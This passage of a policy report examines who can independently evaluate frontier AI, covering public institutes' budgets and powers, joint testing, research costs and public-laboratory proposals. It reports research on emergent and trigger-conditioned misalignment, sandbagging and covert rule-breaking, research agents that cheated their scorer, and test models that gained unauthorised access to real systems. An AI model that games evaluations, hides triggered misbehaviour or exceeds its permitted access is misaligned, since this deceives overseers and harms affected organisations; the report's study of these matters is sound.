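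A law could give researchers access too. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from large online platforms if they show that the request is necessary and proportionate, though a platform can propose alternative data. A similar rule for AI could cover old checkpoints or records of past incidents, which are less sensitive than a laboratory's newest model. The researchers would still need somewhere to run their experiments.

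## What can public institutes do that private evaluators cannot?

A government can give its researchers things that private evaluators lack, such as secret intelligence about real attackers, time on public supercomputers and a budget set several years ahead. It can also pass a law requiring laboratories to hand over models for testing. No public institute yet has all of these. UK AISI has the largest budget of any government body that regularly tests frontier models, but it can't compel laboratories to provide them, and in September 2026 the White House asked two American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute.

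### UK AISI's resources

Britain's science department, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for UK AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The £60 million, about $80 million, is roughly ten times what METR spent in 2024. DSIT meant it to "maintain current operations", but the sum doesn't rise with prices, so at 2% inflation it would buy about 6% less in the last of those four years than in the first.

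In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury didn't say how many years the money would cover. If it covered the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year.

The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, about four times as many as METR. It also has priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that it shares with universities. The government's 2025 spending plans included a twentyfold expansion of this resource, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported.

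The institute's legal position is much weaker. No act of Parliament sets out its job or gives it powers. In June 2025 it was a directorate of DSIT, so ministers could change its remit without new legislation. It tests unreleased models only because developers have signed voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### What UK AISI does besides testing

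UK AISI has changed how others do research by giving away Inspect, the program it built and uses to write its own tests. Inspect sends prompts to a model, supplies an AI agent with tools, and can have a second model grade the answers, so evaluators don't have to build these functions again for each new test. In January 2026, METR moved its time-horizon measurements to Inspect from software it had written itself.

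Some questions also require human subjects. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who attempt a task with an AI model's help with people who use ordinary tools such as a search engine. The AI Security Institute found such studies too slow to run for every danger, but it uses them to decide what level of model ability should cause concern. Cheaper automatic tests can then detect when a model reaches that level.

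Persuasion is another subject that researchers can't study well without human participants. In its early work on AI's effects on society, the AI Security Institute gave priority to how far models can manipulate people's beliefs. The results depend heavily on how a study is designed. People can change an answer on a questionnaire without consequence, so a real decision, such as whether to give money, is better evidence. A model that is more persuasive than ordinary volunteers may also be less persuasive than a skilled campaigner.

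The institute also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with about £15 million for work on keeping AI systems under control and faithful to their developers' intentions. A separate £5 million fund offers grants of up to £200,000 for research on AI security, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Grants let the institute influence what universities study without hiring the researchers itself. Anthropic is among the Alignment Project's backers, however, so this public programme isn't entirely free of laboratory money.

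UK AISI does well on three of the five marks of research capacity: staff, funding and setting its own agenda. No laboratory can withdraw its core budget, and it can choose research that no single model release prompted, such as the work its alignment grants pay for.

UK AISI's record on the other two marks is mixed. It can fine-tune open-weight models, and in its sandbagging contest with FAR.AI and Anthropic, a red team prepared models that hid their abilities. But it mostly studies models that others have built, and it needs a developer's permission to modify a closed one. It can run its own experiments on the public supercomputers, but it can't run a closed model there unless the developer hands over the weights.

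### Secrets, law and money

Secret intelligence is most useful for deciding what to test. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon should concentrate on the steps that stop real attackers. The AI Security Institute wrote that this analysis often needs highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might take them. A private evaluator such as SecureBio can employ excellent biologists, but it can't routinely see what a security service knows about a particular terrorist group. But an institute can't publish a test built on secrets, so other researchers can't check or improve it.

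The European Union is ahead in legal power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the developer to provide access. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.95 billion, compared with the $1 million that the Illinois audit law allows for a first violation.

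The AI Office has had these powers for only a few months and relies on contractors for much of the expertise needed to use them. METR, for example, advises it on the risk of losing control of AI. If the office ordered a developer to open a model to inspection, it might have to hire the same private evaluators who depend on that developer's goodwill for their other work.

CAISI, the American institute, has a small budget and no legal power of its own. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. It works through agreements with developers. Its predecessor signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an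 eighth of UK AISI's.

| Institute | Secret intelligence | Power over developers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | From British security agencies | None, only voluntary agreements | £60 million a year planned until March 2030, plus £120 million |
| CAISI | From American security agencies | None of its own, only voluntary agreements | About $10 million a year |
| EU AI Office | Only what member states share | Can evaluate models and fine developers | – |

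Britain may give its officials more power over AI incidents. The government plans to amend its cyber security bill to require reports of serious incidents and near misses, most of which the Illinois law leaves out, and to let officials review them properly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The October budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports. If the unit gets a legal right to records, it could inspect them without a company's permission, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to ask OpenAI for. It will also need people with the same skills as UK AISI's staff.

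### When Washington wanted to test first

UK AISI's lack of legal power began to matter in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

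Three weeks later the two companies launched more models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked them to keep these from UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first. This is a reasonable aim if a model can find unknown flaws in government software. But British officials use the same software, and the delay left them less time to protect it.

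American officials could go first because the companies are American, and the size of each country's institute had little to do with it. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the US government had stopped Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An American non-profit could in principle have received Mythos 5.1 when the British government could not, so an evaluator's nationality can matter more than whether it is public or private.

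Unlike private evaluators, a public institute has ministers who can lobby for its access to models. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan had lobbied for this access himself, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping the talks. But he wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last, saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

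UK AISI also had to be careful about what it said. Its spokesperson gave ITPro almost the same statement that the British government gave Business Standard, praising the close relationship with Washington. METR can say publicly when it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, but UK AISI belongs to a government that needs American cooperation on many other matters, so it is poorly placed to complain about an American decision.

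### Who designs a test and who runs it

Public institutes from nine countries and the European Union also test models together through an international network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studies the three joint exercises the network has published and records what each of the ten members did. It distinguishes two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what a test covers, how to score it and how to analyse the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the resources a test needs, such as computers, money and access to models.

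Kenya's part in the exercises shows why the distinction matters. In February 2025 the institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Singapore's institute led the work, ran all the tests on its own platform, and wrote the guide for the people who judged the answers. Kenya's staff judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language.

When the institutes tested AI agents in July 2025, Kenya's researchers built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation that reflected dangers in their own region. But Singapore ran those tasks on its platform and scored them by its own rules. The published record does not show that Kenya has a right to run them again, so if a new model came out the next month, Kenya would have no documented way to test it with these tasks.

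The table groups the ten institutes by what the published records show them doing.

| Record across the three exercises | Institutes |
|---|---|
| Led at least part of every exercise and ran models each time | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Led at least part of one exercise and ran models in it | Japan, United States |
| Never led, but designed new parts and ran models | Australia (both in two exercises), France (designed in two, ran models in one), South Korea (both in one) |
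| Ran models without designing anything new | EU AI Office (one exercise) |
| Designed new tasks without running models | Kenya (one exercise) |
| Translated, judged and analysed answers only | Canada |

National wealth doesn't fully explain these differences, because Canada has no record of running a model either. The EU AI Office is the only member that ran tests without designing any. It has the strongest legal powers of the ten, and its small part in designing tests fits with its reliance on contractors.

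Adan and colleagues worked from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. They can't tell whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models and couldn't, or agreed to specialise in something else. The first exercise, in November 2024, is especially hard to judge because its report names only the three institutes that led it.

Some evidence suggests that the division of work affected quality. In the exercise on agents, an AI model scored the results and people checked them. The two disagreed in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the scoring. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the exercise, and Kenya had no control over the scoring. So the people best able to notice mistakes in these languages had the least power to correct them, though this doesn't prove that sharing control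 would have prevented the mistakes.

Adan and colleagues also examined 12 evaluation projects concerned with Africa. When African researchers designed a project but relied on someone else's computers or model access, they were at most partly independent. One such team, which included several OpenAI employees, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic using free credits from OpenAI. The result is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

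The two projects rated most independent were small. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation. Two South African universities used their own computers and some rented ones, with no outside funding. So for modest questions, a private or university team that controls its own hardware can be as independent as a public institute. None of the 12 projects had a permanent team with dedicated computers and several years of funding, which a government is well placed to provide.

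The same distinction applies to UK AISI. Among the institutes, it is a leader and controls both the design and the running of tests. However, when it tests an unreleased model from Anthropic or OpenAI, it can write the questions but the company can withdraw the model. Its position then resembles Kenya's, despite its far larger budget. The first two joint exercises avoided this problem because the institutes used models whose weights anyone could download.

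Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of an exercise, and be allowed to publish separately and keep using the tests it helped to build. UK AISI and Singapore could grant most of this themselves when they test open-weight models. For closed models, they would first have to obtain the same terms from the laboratories.

### The argument for private auditors

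Brundage and colleagues think private organisations should do most of the auditing of frontier AI. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and to adapt as quickly as the technology changes. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. Private auditors with different incentives and skills would spread that power out. Governments would still set standards, approve auditors and punish negligence, as they do in finance.

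UK AISI is a strong counter-example on hiring, since it built one of the world's largest teams of its kind within about a year of its founding. But the argument is about most governments, and the other two institutes fit it better. The American agency is small, and the EU AI Office buys in expertise. Britain may be an exception, and a flat budget will make it harder to remain one as competitors' pay rises.

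The argument about speed is less convincing, because being part of a government doesn't seem to slow the tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned its testing in three tiers. Automatic tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report. If they reveal something worrying, specialists spend another week or two trying to bring out the model's full ability. A very serious finding leads to several weeks of testing by experts in the relevant field and sometimes a study with human subjects. METR's standard measurement also takes at least one to two weeks. AISI's worst recent delay came from a dispute over access.

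That dispute supports the worry about power, because a single request from the White House was enough to make two competing companies' new models unavailable to an experienced evaluator in an allied country. But private auditors may be no safer, since the White House could ask a company to keep a model from them too, and they would have no government to argue their case. Having several auditors in several countries would offer more protection than replacing public auditors with private ones.

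Governments also have their own interests. The package that gave UK AISI its extra £120 million included £60 million for a state fund that invests in British AI companies. As part of the package, the government also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which HM Treasury says will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is separate from UK AISI, but the credits are worth more than three times UK AISI's planned annual budget. A minister who wanted to keep them would have a reason to avoid a quarrel with either company. METR's free tokens create the same kind of pressure on a much smaller scale.

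Brundage and colleagues' argument is stronger for audits than for research. Auditing every large developer every year takes many people and a lot of routine work, which private firms could share among themselves. A research institute doesn't have to cover every company, so it can spend three years on one difficult question, which few private customers would pay for. Private auditors could report common problems to a public institute, which could then develop better tests for them.

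### New names and new remits

Ministers can redirect a public institute much faster than they can build one. When the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, it also gave the institute a stronger focus on crime and national security. The US government dropped "Safety" from its institute's name in June, and the international network dropped the word from its own name later that year.

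In Britain the change was mostly one of emphasis. The AI Security Institute already prioritised testing whether models could help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons under its old name. It has survived two changes of prime minister since Rishi Sunak's government founded it, and its funding has grown. An institute that answers to ministers can evidently last, at least while they see it as a source of national prestige.

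The United States has participated less consistently. It helped to lead the network's first joint exercise in November 2024, but its only recorded contribution to the second was some input on the cybersecurity analysis. The third, in July 2025, went ahead without the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are based. The timing suggests that the new administration was less interested, though Adan and colleagues give no reason for the absence.

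Even Britain's long budget isn't guaranteed, because DSIT describes its figures as a guide and reserves the right to move money away from work that falls short of its expectations. Unlike a private evaluator, which can look for new donors, a public institute has no easy replacement for a government that loses interest. An institute that depends on a single department also has little protection if a minister considers its findings inconvenient. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving the institute a legal mandate and a director whom ministers can't dismiss at will.

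## What capacity would outside research on frontier AI need?

Secure funding and a legal mandate would let an outside institution choose its own questions, but it would also need the means to answer them. The resources required depend heavily on the question. For example, one of the most influential safety findings of 2025 required little more than a good idea and customer access to an OpenAI model.

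### A discovery from outside the laboratories

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither had the same broad effect in their tests, so the apparent malice of the original answers seemed to matter more than the flaws in the code.

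OpenAI researchers soon took up the question, describing their work in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) as building on Betley's. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model on wrong advice in any of eight other fields had a similar effect. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

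Wang and colleagues could also run experiments that Betley's team could not. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and found about as much misalignment as in the ordinary version. They also produced misalignment in another model, o3-mini, through reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer and so can't simply copy malicious examples.

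They then examined GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, strengthened each one, and kept the ten that most affected behaviour. The feature with the largest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Fine-tuning one of those versions on just 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score back to zero.

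Outside researchers then showed that such repairs can be less complete than they look. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model answered ordinary questions normally. When they told it to format its answers like code, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, but still only 0.41% of the time. The effect was much larger when they mixed the two kinds of data. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when the instructions resembled a coding task.

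Dubiński and colleagues studied inoculation prompting, a technique Anthropic has used in training its own models. The developer tells the model during training that a bad behaviour is acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn to see itself as malicious. The researchers couldn't study Anthropic's training directly, so they had to presume that its reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, and they built a small imitation of it. In GPT-4.1, the imitation reduced misaligned answers to the original training prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. Only Anthropic can check whether its real models have the same weakness.

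Other groups have studied the question in different models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests three models that gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time after fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports material. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play in every model studied. This broadly fits what OpenAI had found inside GPT-4o 14 months earlier. OpenAI also published a further study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. Judged by how much other researchers have taken it up, the work on emergent misalignment is a clearer case of outsiders shaping technical research than METR's time horizon.

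Apollo Research needed OpenAI's help for the study of covert behaviour that they published together in September 2025. The study tested whether training could stop a model from secretly breaking rules or hiding information. Apollo could design the tests, but only OpenAI could retrain its models and compare them before and after.

### Five levels of capacity

The table gives rough orders of magnitude for a single project at each level.

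| Capacity | Questions it opens | Staff | Cost | Laboratory's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query a model | What does the model do, and how often? | 1–5 | $100 to $500,000 | Ordinary terms of use, once the model is public |
| Fine-tune an open-weight model | How does narrow training change behaviour? Can an auditor find what a model hides? | 2–10 | $100 to $10,000 in compute | Not needed |
| Run reinforcement learning on an open-weight model | Which rewards teach a model to cheat or conceal? | 5–20, including engineers | $1,000 to several million in compute | Not needed |
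| Study checkpoints from a laboratory's training run | When and why did a frontier model acquire a tendency? | About 6, for several months | About $600,000 in labour, plus compute | Essential |
| Train a large model from scratch | How do training data and basic design affect safety? | Dozens to hundreds | $9 million to $700 million for the final run | Not needed |

Querying a model costs little when the research question is narrow. The usual test for emergent misalignment involves asking a model eight questions 100 times each, which costs a few dollars. Long agent tasks cost far more, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of credits. The software can be free, because UK AISI gives away Inspect and METR has released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud.

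The estimate for studying checkpoints assumes about 500 working days at $150 an hour, which is as much work as Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI. The main obstacle is getting the laboratories' consent, not money. Outsiders can practise on the Olmo models, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their checkpoints and training data, but these models are well behind the frontier.

### What the computing costs

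Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule gives the total:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model performs about two operations per parameter to read a token, a multiplication and an addition. During training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter for each token. The examples below assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

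Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens, takes 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is less than an hour of one chip's time and costs under $2. In practice a team would need several chips to hold the model and would repeat the experiment many times, but it would still spend far more on salaries than on computing.

Reinforcement learning costs more because the model must write its own attempts before learning from them. If it wrote 2 billion tokens, then for each token, writing would take about two operations per parameter and learning would take six, for a total of 1.12 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 780 chip-hours, or $1,600. The real bill would probably be several times higher because chips are less efficient at writing text than at training. Tasks that take an agent hours can use far more tokens, so a project could easily cost millions of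 dollars.

Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens is a much larger undertaking:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 4.4 million chip-hours

4.4 million × $2 ≈ $9 million

The run would take about three months on 2,000 chips. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost about $700 million and take nearly five months even on 100,000 chips.

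Epoch AI publishes estimates of the compute behind many real models, along with their scores on its capabilities index. The table also lists what each model would cost on the same terms.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | Index score | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 141 | $7 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148 | $8 million |
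| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 | $92 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 | $700 million |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the estimated compute. It came out six months later, and developers learn to use compute better over time. A skilled team with a modest budget might therefore come close to last year's frontier, but skill is harder to buy than compute, and a $9 million training run by beginners could easily produce a much weaker model.

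The assumed price of $2 an hour may be too low. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, which could push up the price of chips. At $4 an hour, the two training runs would cost $18 million and $1.4 billion.

These sums also cover only one successful run. They leave out failed runs, the smaller experiments used to decide how to set up the large run, data collection and cleaning, any further training that turns the raw model into a useful assistant, and salaries. A team of 50, each earning the highest salary on METR's 2024 return, would cost about $12 million a year, more than the computing for the smaller run.

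Much research on training doesn't require a large model. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would cost under $200 on the same terms, so a university could train hundreds of them with different data or designs. But it is hard to know whether a result from a small model will hold in one a hundred times larger.

### What outsiders can study without permission

Open-weight models make a lot of independent research possible because they are close behind the best closed models. On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated three months. The gap was eight points on Epoch AI's index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

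The gap varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking skills as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly. The newsletter Interconnects argues that indexes like Epoch AI's are incomplete because they test models in simple, standard software, while developers train them to work in more elaborate coding tools, so the real gap for an agent at work could be larger or smaller.

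A few months' delay hardly matters for research on how models in general behave. The discovery of emergent misalignment, for example, would have been just as interesting four months later. Outsiders can study how the effects of fine-tuning spread from one subject to another, how rewards lead to cheating, and how well monitors catch a misbehaving agent, all without asking a laboratory. Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight models to measure how access affects lie detection, and a well-funded institute could do the same with dozens.

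The delay matters much more to anyone who wants to warn the public about a new danger. If a closed model were the first to be able to break into well-defended systems, an outsider who relied on open models might wait half a year to study that ability. Epoch AI's comparison also leaves out internal models, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Two models with similar scores can have different faults, because their developers choose different data, rewards and safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't learn from an open model whether OpenAI's training taught its agents to falsify records. They need the laboratory's consent to study its checkpoints, its monitoring and the causes of its incidents.

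The supply of open models isn't guaranteed. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an API. If other developers did the same, outsiders could keep using old open models, but these would fall further behind the newest closed ones. An institution that could train its own models would be less exposed to this risk.

### Research by AI agents

AI agents have begun to supply another scarce resource, researchers' time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe experiments at Anthropic in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, repeating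 the same cycle:

1. The agent reads a survey of the literature and the results that the other agents have posted.
2. It chooses a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. A separate AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks and posts the result.

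The score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a method raises a model's score from 40% to 85%, it closes 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. The program takes the geometric mean across the benchmarks (it multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root), so a method that scores zero on one benchmark scores zero overall.

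The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults for which human safety researchers had also proposed methods, the agents beat the best human method after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favours the agents because they could test about 150 methods for each fault and keep the best, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours for a proposal and never saw how it performed. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, and six human proposals closed 20%. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

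The low cost is harder to dispute. Chen and colleagues put an agent's cost at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and five chips at $2 an hour would add $480. The total of $1,440 is less than the cost of one researcher for ten hours, but it excludes monitoring the agents and scoring their methods.

The agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The monitor caught these cases partly because the agents' written reasoning revealed them, so it might miss an agent that cheated more carefully.

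Work on measurable faults is the easiest part of alignment research to automate. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that many important tasks are vague and hard to supervise. On these tasks, even an honest agent could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, and everyone would trust the result. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to such tasks.

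Outsiders can already buy much of this labour. Anthropic has published the software that runs the agents, and any customer can pay to use its released models. An independent group with $100,000 could therefore repeat the main experiment many times.

Outside researchers mainly lack the newest agents and the most important models to study. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Outside researchers could not have run this test without Anthropic's checkpoint.

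If agents keep improving, a laboratory that has better agents months before anyone else could test many more ideas than an outside institute. The institute might compensate by choosing neglected questions, but only if it had enough chips, since agents can propose experiments much faster than a small cluster can run them. The institute might prefer an open-weight agent for research that could embarrass a laboratory, even if that agent were somewhat less capable.

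### Safe places to run dangerous tests

Outside researchers who test AI models' hacking skills need facilities that a capable agent can't escape. Several tests in 2026 reached real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the tests. The models could reach the internet because an outside company's test environment was set up incorrectly, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

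Anthropic found these cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts with AI agents. The search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August only because they were assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic has since published an assessment of all four incidents.

UK AISI also had an accident: it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* describes another incident at Meta. Accidents have happened at laboratories, a commercial supplier and one of the best-funded public institutes, so neither money nor public ownership is enough to prevent them.

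Cutting a test off from the internet makes it safer but sometimes less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A good facility would need a convincing imitation of outside systems, complete records of what agents do, and staff who can stop a test midway. Even these measures may not be enough for future models. Lawrence Chan told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

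Evaluators also have to keep human attackers out. In March 2026, thieves stole METR's key to public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. They got in through an app that a METR researcher had built with AI help, where a flaw had silently disabled the login. METR failed to notice the theft partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens and often produce error messages. The credits were also free, so METR didn't see a rising bill.

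In May, the attackers who failed to reach METR's internal data also tried to trick its staff, perhaps to get access to frontier models. At about the same time, a bug in a public website exposed a database that accidentally included sensitive material. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug.

METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and set spending alerts on keys where it can. A university group with three researchers could hardly do as much. It could still study small open-weight models safely on ordinary computers, but it shouldn't hold keys to unreleased models or run hacking agents without safeguards. Several small groups could share a secure facility, though one with keys to several laboratories' models would be a more attractive target than any single group.

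## Should governments build a laboratory that trains its own models?

A public laboratory that trained its own models could study them from the first checkpoint without needing a company's permission. It would still have models to study if companies stopped publishing weights. Many proposals for such a laboratory are named after CERN, the European particle physics centre that governments fund jointly. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) cites a count of fourteen "CERN for AI" proposals, which range from shared computing centres to international sites for safety tests.

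### Three proposals

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published the most detailed proposal for such a laboratory. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) proposes a European institution that would mainly work on making AI trustworthy, rather than copy American companies. The institution would run three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematically guaranteed limits on their behaviour. It could still train large general-purpose models, both as parts of these systems and to gain experience.

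They estimated that competing with the leading companies' hardware by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI chips. One to five campuses would house them. The first three years would cost €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
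| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year each | €4.5 billion |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion |
| Other running costs | €1 billion |

The electricity figure looks too high, because the assumed power use and prices give about €0.9 billion, but the difference hardly affects the total.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to govern such a laboratory. Politicians from the member countries would sit on the main board, with votes partly weighted by what each country paid. They would appoint the director and approve major decisions about scaling up and releasing models, but stay out of daily management. Two boards of independent experts would advise them. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join as founding members alongside European Union countries. Universities and companies would carry out much of the open research, while in-house teams did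 sensitive work and trained the largest models. At least a quarter of the spending on staff and compute would go to basic research, because quick applications might otherwise absorb that money.

In June 2023, the Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose* proposed a British national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel. It would test advanced models, look for ways to control them and design new ones that are easier to understand. It would stay close to the frontier but not push capabilities further unless safety also improved. Companies would give it details of their models under a voluntary pledge or a legal requirement.

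The Blair plan sets no budget for Sentinel, but it uses DeepMind's budget before its merger with Google, roughly £1 billion a year, as a yardstick, and warns that an underfunded laboratory would be worse than none. A technical expert would lead Sentinel, with the same freedom as ARIA, a British research funder that can hire and spend without many of the usual government procedures. UK AISI, which Britain founded five months after the plan, does much of the testing that Sentinel would have done, on a planned budget of 6% of that amount.

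Wallsten's design has almost nothing in common with these two. The Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, published it, though the views are his own. Ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers would study the strategy and economics of AI, helped by 20 to 30 visitors a year. The institution would cost $11.62 million a year, including only $300,000 for computing and data. AI companies could provide an irrevocable $250 million endowment, and a 5% return would cover the annual budget.

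Wallsten bases his proposal on RAND, whose researchers developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence without needing nuclear material. The scholars he proposes would study, for example, whether an agreement between countries could work if they could only partly verify compliance. He wants them outside government because ministers can quickly change an institute's purpose, as happened to the American institute in 2025.

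Wallsten argues that these scholars would need no access to companies' models or training data. This is convincing for questions about competition between countries, but less convincing for assessing whether safety policies constrain companies or for establishing agreed facts after an accident, which he also wants the scholars to do. The facts about the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's transcripts, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey depended on confidential evidence. Wallsten's institution could make good use of such findings, but someone else would have to produce them.

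### What public bodies have built so far

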